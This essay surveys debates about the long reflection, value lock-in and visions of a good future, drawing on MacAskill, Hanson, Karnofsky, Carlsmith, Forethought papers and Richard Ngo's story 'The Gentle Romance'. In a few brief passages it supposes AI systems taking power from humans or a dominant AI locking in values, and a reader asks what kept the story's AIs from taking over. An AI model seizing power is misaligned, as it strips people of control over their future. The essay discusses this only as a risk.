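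*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that a long pause could make people worse at thinking. War, commerce and engineering penalise those who misunderstand the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because their followers stigmatise everyone else. If growth stopped, people could gain resources only by taking them from others, and they would use moral arguments to compete for them. The essay also points out a conflict in MacAskill's proposals. A limit on population might force the most attractive countries to close their borders, and migration would then no longer show where people preferred to live.

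These objections apply mainly to a reflection without economic growth, which MacAskill doesn't clearly demand. The essay's alternative is to reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles other galaxies, but that could spread mistakes too far to correct. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that people who had set out for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them. It suggests that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000, which would leave much less time for stagnation.

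### Hanson's objections

Hanson had attacked the proposal before MacAskill's book came out. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argued that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government, with far more intrusive powers than it would need to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

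Hanson's reply to the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), distinguishes two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or competition could continue until the fittest values prevailed everywhere. Hanson doubts that such a takeover would happen. He notes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly, and so does software. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on an AI becoming more powerful than the rest of the world very quickly, which he considers unlikely. He adds that any power that did dominate Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

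Competition may eventually make values converge, but Hanson expects them to converge much faster if central bodies regulate that competition. A power strong enough to hold nations back while everyone reflected could also impose its own values. He suspects many people favour such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition. His reply is therefore more about the dangers of managing drift than about whether drift is good.

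The point about firms and software is a good objection to the idea that immortality alone would lock in values. But Finnveden and colleagues also rely on restarting minds and comparing several copies of them, which no firm can do with its founders. If these methods work, Hanson's warning about central powers becomes more serious, because a government supervising the long reflection could use them to make its own rule permanent.

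### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill returned to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which Forethought published in August 2025. In it, he answers the objection that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing people do now will predictably affect the very distant future. He argues that several events with a meaningful chance of happening in our lifetimes could have effects about as lasting as extinction.

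Some advanced technologies would give people more control over the future. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Rulers could live forever, or copy themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. People could also design their successors to share their values, or modify their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief.

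Other developments would remove things that used to upset the plans of the powerful. New inventions would stop disturbing society once people had discovered nearly everything there is to discover. A single dominant country would have no rivals. And if defending territory became much easier than conquering it, even a divided world could keep the same balance of power forever.

Immortality alone would contribute less to value lock-in than the Stalin example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most of the danger of lock-in would have to come from combining long life with copying, loyal AI and the other mechanisms.

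Rulers wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. A government that could secure its power for ten years could use those years to prepare for another twenty, and those twenty to prepare for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone could fix values permanently.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, the variance is 2,500, and a one-third reduction leaves about 1,667. Events this century could cause that reduction by shifting the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. The same reduction could also come from a one-in-three chance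 of settling the outcome completely, with no change otherwise. The estimate is a personal judgment that MacAskill doesn't derive from the mechanisms.

Ngo assumed that values would keep changing unless someone prevented it. MacAskill disputes this because people might stop the change merely by protecting their power or raising children who agree with them. He also warns that moral progress may depend on new generations forming their own views, and that people who can design their descendants may entrench the moral norms of their day without intending to.

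Several of his mechanisms are also on Ngo's list. Ngo is undecided about self-modification and designed children, but he welcomes longer lives, stronger coordination and expansion into space. Settling space might not keep values as open as Ngo's hopes for diversity suggest. If star systems are easy to defend, the groups that claim them first could keep them forever. Humanity would then have many branches with different values, but no branch would face outside pressure to change its values.

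## How later writers have described a good future, 2021 to 2026

Ngo's list runs from curing diseases to merging minds, but he doesn't say how far people should go. Karnofsky took up this question in *Visualizing Utopia* (2021). He had already argued that utopias are poorly received because they tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. A utopia that changes very little about the present can avoid these faults, but it won't inspire anyone. Karnofsky therefore described a range of worlds, hoping readers would find some point in that range that satisfied them.

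### From a world without cancer to constant pleasure

At the conservative end, the world is the same as today's but without cancer. Readers can then remove other things they consider plainly bad, such as hunger and racism. His world of constant pleasure is at the radical end.

Karnofsky puts two worlds in between. In the more conservative one, nobody has to work for food or medical care, violence does no permanent damage, and technology allows much more ambitious art. One work is a simulation that takes its audience through the first fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart. Soon after the divorce, the person wanders into a bar and hears music that perfectly suits the moment. The simulation ends there, and people call the whole work a "song". Artists still compete for fans, and many of them fail. The more radical world is similar, but meditation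 has made nearly everyone calmer, so failure hurts less and people envy each other less. Karnofsky thought even this change made the world sound a little duller and more alien.

He keeps jealousy and cliques in the first of these worlds because he expects people to miss the social life they come from. Ngo considers much of this competition wasteful. In the calmer world, status rankings remain but people care less about their place in them, which is a different approach from Ngo's small communities and age hierarchies.

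Karnofsky's last proposal is a meta-utopia. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, one to each of these worlds, and chooses a door along with a rule for reconsidering the choice. The rule might let someone remember the waiting room and return at any time by silently reciting a code, or have them forget it and return after ten years. People live long enough to try each world about twice, for 60 to 70 years each time, and anyone can design another world to add to the four. Karnofsky found this arrangement fairly satisfying, which he wouldn't say of any of the four worlds.

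The ten-year rule is the kind of guardrail that Ngo wanted but didn't describe. It would bring back even someone who no longer wished to leave because of the constant pleasure. But that person might still have the desires they acquired behind the door, and would then choose it again. The doors also separate people. A woman whose husband picked a different world would have to follow him or live without him, so the proposal leaves out relationships, much as Ngo complained that Bostrom did.

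Karnofsky expects people to improve the world through many separate decisions rather than by building a utopia from a design, and thinks the result could be far better than anything he can imagine now. A change that sounds bad when everyone has to make it may be good when some people choose it and others don't. Attitudes to casual sex, for instance, have moved towards those in *Brave New World*, but people who want to be monogamous face little pressure to stop. He adds that someone who lived through the last 300 years one step at a time might feel all right about them. People could get used to a long decline in the same way, so this point is less reassuring.

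### How much better than a repaired present

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in January 2021 that people who picture a good future as the present with its worst problems fixed are missing most of what the future could offer. The EA Forum reading list *Flourishing futures* includes both his essay and Ngo's.

Carlsmith distinguishes concrete utopias from sublime ones. A concrete utopia describes life in familiar terms, such as short working hours or a friend's dream of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games. He worries that these utopias are much too small. He borrows a comparison from Bostrom, in which apes consider whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas as an advantage. The apes are right about the bananas, but they have no idea what else being human involves.

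A sublime utopia emphasises how far the future would exceed present understanding. It avoids the apes' mistake, but it can have so little content that nobody cares about it. Carlsmith's solution is to start from the best moments people have already had, when life suddenly seemed more vivid or more loving than they knew it could be, and imagine going much further in the same direction. He thinks this also works for relationships and communities. Ngo's hope for everyday ecstasy starts from the same kind of moment.

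The best moments show that a human life can be that good for a while. Carlsmith admits that they don't strictly prove anything better is possible, but he thinks it very likely. The brain runs on about 20 watts and its signals travel at most a few hundred metres per second, far below the physical limits. However, a larger or faster mind would not necessarily have a better life. Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that human values are small, so that people don't or can't care about experiences much deeper than those they have now.

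Some people dismiss hopes like Carlsmith's as religion for computer enthusiasts. He replies that a utopia would be a physical place with its own frictions and limits, and that wonder and hope are still reasonable attitudes towards it. A more serious objection is that people who believed they were building paradise have been willing to kill those who stood in the way. Carlsmith accepts this history and concludes that nobody should try to work out a utopia in detail now, and that people should protect the chance for a wiser and safer species to build one. Others think such dreams encourage greed or neglect of the present. He answers that protecting that chance means working on present problems, and that people need a rough idea of what they could lose.

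Ngo's list includes both concrete descriptions, such as teaching people to be good friends, and sublime ones, such as the states of consciousness he calls inconceivable. If Carlsmith is right, a society could achieve all the concrete entries and still be closer to the present than to the best possible future.

### Why a good future might lose most of its value

MacAskill (2025) made a similar point with numbers in *Better Futures*. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%. Making every surviving future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. These figures are close to MacAskill's own views. He still ranks the two goals as roughly equal priorities, because he is unsure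 how much anyone can do to improve the surviving futures.

The series' essay "No Easy Eutopia", which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, defines these values through gambles. Extinction counts as 0 and a best feasible future as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. So anyone who values a wonderful-sounding future below 0.5 must think the coin toss is better. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that taking such a gamble on other people's behalf could still be wrong.

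They test the idea on a world they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion happy people live there at any time, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. The inhabitants can choose among many cultures, war has ended, and animals suffer very little. Most readers of Ngo's list would probably be delighted with this world, though Ngo hoped for trillions of people.

A seemingly good future could still have a serious flaw that few of its inhabitants noticed. If more happy lives make the world better, a society that stayed in one solar system might miss almost all possible value, since a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much. People might own digital minds as property, or give them full voting rights and soon lose control of society to them. People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. A future of blissful beings without friendship or knowledge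 would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves, but a future full of friendship and knowledge would waste enormous resources if only pleasure matters. In many of these cases, no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than a sum. Suppose there are ten factors and each scores 0.9 out of 1. Their average is 0.9, but their product is about 0.35. If one factor falls to zero, the average drops only to 0.81, but the product drops to zero.

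In this model, every improvement on a list is still an improvement as long as no other factor is at zero, so the model is less of a problem for Ngo than Gaus's argument, in which a change can be good in one society and bad in another. But the benefits can differ greatly in size, which Ngo's test leaves out. Suppose nine factors score 0.9 and the tenth scores 0.1, for a product of about 0.039. Raising one of the nine to 1 adds about 0.004, while raising the tenth to 0.9 adds 0.31, about seventy times as much. People who started with the easiest improvements could therefore achieve most of the list and gain very little, especially if nobody had thought to include the weak factor.

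These results assume that a low score in one factor ruins the others, so that no amount of happiness can make up for a lack of freedom. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression, and whose life may therefore be much closer to average than to excellent. But an average life still has value, and if the worst realistic score for any factor were 0.5, one failure among the ten would reduce the product to about 0.19, not zero. The model also cannot properly represent futures worse than extinction, because one negative factor would make the whole product negative and two would cancel out.

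The factors also have to be fairly independent. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while one in a thousand reaches about 0.48, so the average is about 7% of the one-in-a-thousand result. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average would be about 17% of the one-in-a-thousand result in that case. Wisdom or good government might link the factors this way by helping with many problems at once.

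Someone who holds what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "easygoing liberalism" could reject the model altogether. On this view, a good future requires only that people get to live as they want, so wealth and freedom are nearly enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people could have what they want and still be badly wrong about population or digital minds. That will persuade only those who already think such questions have better and worse answers, or who care what they would believe after more thought.

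Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that a narrow target need not be hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. The paper uses this comparison to resist the conclusion that the future will be worth almost nothing. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1% of what it could be. After considering how people might agree on a good future or bargain towards one, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

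### Whether present agreement will last

Most people already want health, wealth and freedom to run their own lives. Respondents to Karnofsky's survey gave similar goods high scores, and many of Ngo's entries rely on the same agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this agreement is much evidence of whether people will agree later.

Their main reason is that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a hospital while there are diseases to cure. But with enough technology, the first might redesign people to live in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a loss.

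Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People may also agree partly because they haven't thought about ethics for very long. Two people who start from the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

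The walking example depends on the assumption that reflection doesn't lead people to the same values. If people were correcting the same mistakes, more thought could bring them closer together. Forethought accepts that AI advisers could clear up many factual disagreements and errors of reasoning, but expects people with different starting points to keep disagreeing about values. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put more hope in trade between people who want different things.

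People's agreement about what to avoid may last longer than their agreement about what to pursue. In a discussion of *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a commenter argued that human values converge more on bad outcomes than on good ones, in reply to a suggestion that work on better futures might lead back to familiar causes such as peace and democracy. If the commenter is right, Ngo's entries on war and disease will keep their support much longer than his entries on new emotions or linked minds.

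### A waystation instead of an ideal

MacAskill responds to this uncertainty by aiming for a point along the way rather than a final destination. Forethought's *Viatopia*, published on 7 January 2026, defines viatopia as an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where to go. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take.

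MacAskill contrasts the idea with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, and with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopians have always been too confident. He also thinks the step-by-step approach, which Karnofsky prefers, is inadequate for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at everything. Many huge problems would come at once, and people would need a way to decide, for example, whether to hurry towards cures for diseases or slow down to become safer and wiser.

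The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes an equivalent for whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time.

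Much of this also appears in Ngo's entries on humanity overall. Ngo and MacAskill both want people to understand the world better, stop fighting and make moral progress. Ngo also hopes humanity will try many ways of living, which would keep many futures possible. But he hopes for a huge and united humanity, while MacAskill leaves those choices for later, so a society could reach viatopia and then decide to stay small or divided. MacAskill also pays more attention to how people should make decisions, whereas Ngo doesn't describe any debate or institution that would produce the moral progress he hopes for.

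Some readers of Forethought's newsletter doubted that viatopia avoids utopianism. One objected to the word "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to hold such a discussion and that expecting them to reach a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another asked whether AI companies and the public would agree before anyone made irreversible changes. A third reader liked the idea and wanted viatopia to last forever, because a society that finally settled on one grand vision might be making a mistake it couldn't see.

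### Destinations, processes and the way there

*Viatopia* is one of many proposals in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey on the EA Forum. Some specify a destination, such as a permanent bargain in which humans keep part of the universe and their AI successors take the rest. Others specify what the survey calls a generator, a process that should produce good results without fixing them in advance. Viatopia is a generator, as is a liberal world in which communities live as they like and anyone can leave.

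A generator is safer when people don't know what to aim for, but someone still has to maintain it. The survey notes that a right to leave one's community requires an authority strong enough to enforce it, and nobody can opt out of that authority. Karnofsky's waiting room has the same problem, since whoever controls the doors controls everyone. The survey also notes that designers could create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going.

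Ngo's list mixes results, such as an end to loneliness, with processes, such as moral progress and exploring many kinds of society. This makes it more flexible than a blueprint, but it lacks a mechanism for turning the processes into results.

The survey's main criticism is that most positive visions describe a stable world but not the transition to it, when AI is improving quickly, the means of cooperating are unfinished and power is still available to whoever can seize it. For instance, plenty of wealth might eventually make conflict pointless, but people who expected this could fight harder for position before the wealth arrived. The criticism also applies to Ngo's 2020 essay, which doesn't explain how to get from the present to the world he describes, though he didn't set out to do so.

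The survey also treats the hopes that leaders of AI companies usually express, such as curing diseases and producing abundant energy, as inadequate. It supports these goals but notes that abundance can't give everyone high status, as Ngo had said of wealth. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* likewise calls such benefits "a far cry from a complete positive vision".

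### Ngo's fiction

In 2020 a LessWrong reader asked whether anyone had written a story about a future that did well on Ngo's list. Ngo later published many stories about AI and radical change. The best known is probably "The Gentle Romance", which Asimov Press published on 19 January 2025. The inspirations he credits for it include Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", but not the reader's request.

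The story follows a lonely man who reluctantly turns on the AI assistant in his glasses. Another AI learns to predict what he would think after longer reflection, and whispers advice in his own voice. At first the voice is harsh, because he is harsh with himself. He deliberately records kinder messages, the AI copies them, and he finds it easier to be kind. Brain scans then help him understand his fears. He makes friends at a book club and marries a woman called Elena. Over many years, more of his thinking moves to computers, until he and Elena leave their bodies and merge into one person, whom Ngo refers to as "ze". Ze raises three virtual children and joins a mind made up of many friends. When that group can't agree whether to settle the stars, it splits temporarily so that each member can decide alone. The man is by himself for the first time in decades, and looks back with love on the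 person he used to be.

Much of this matches the 2020 essay. The man gains self-understanding, his children learn physics by launching rockets through simulated solar systems, and safeguards make him check every edit to his memory two or three times. But the story also makes joined minds attractive, while in the essay Ngo had been undecided about the loss of individuality. Early in the story, the assistant predicts that a richer world will put more effort into fixing loneliness, whereas Ngo had worried in the essay that wealth might make relationships worse. The assistant's optimism proves justified for this one man, but his story doesn't show that it would be justified for a society.

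Ngo's *Book Announcement* describes *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*, the collection named after the story. It has 22 stories, most of them revised from earlier versions online, and they are all about the struggle to hold on to an identity as technology transforms people's lives. One of the three new stories is set in a simulated utopia that develops inexplicable glitches, and another is about traders who buy and sell reputations while trying to keep their own. According to Manifold, a podcast that interviewed Ngo, the book came out in December 2025.

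Some readers of "The Gentle Romance" on LessWrong found its future inspiring, while others saw a man who lets a machine think for him and then dies, leaving a copy behind. One reader objected to a line comparing the couple's minds to the intertwined roots of two trees, saying that trees in real forests often kill their neighbours. Ngo replied that he believed in very large gains from symbiosis for people who are careful and skilful enough. He said few people are now, and that he wanted to show AI supplying most of the skill.

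Another reader asked what had stopped the AIs in the story from taking over, and what kind of alignment or law could lead to this sort of utopia. The story assumes that somebody solved those problems. Its AIs understand people extremely well, yet the man keeps a job talking to customers long after AI has surpassed him at programming, and by the end the AIs have almost disappeared from view. The reader later found a report of an interview in which Ngo had said he wasn't attached to his stories' unrealistic elements, and concluded that the questions probably had no answers.
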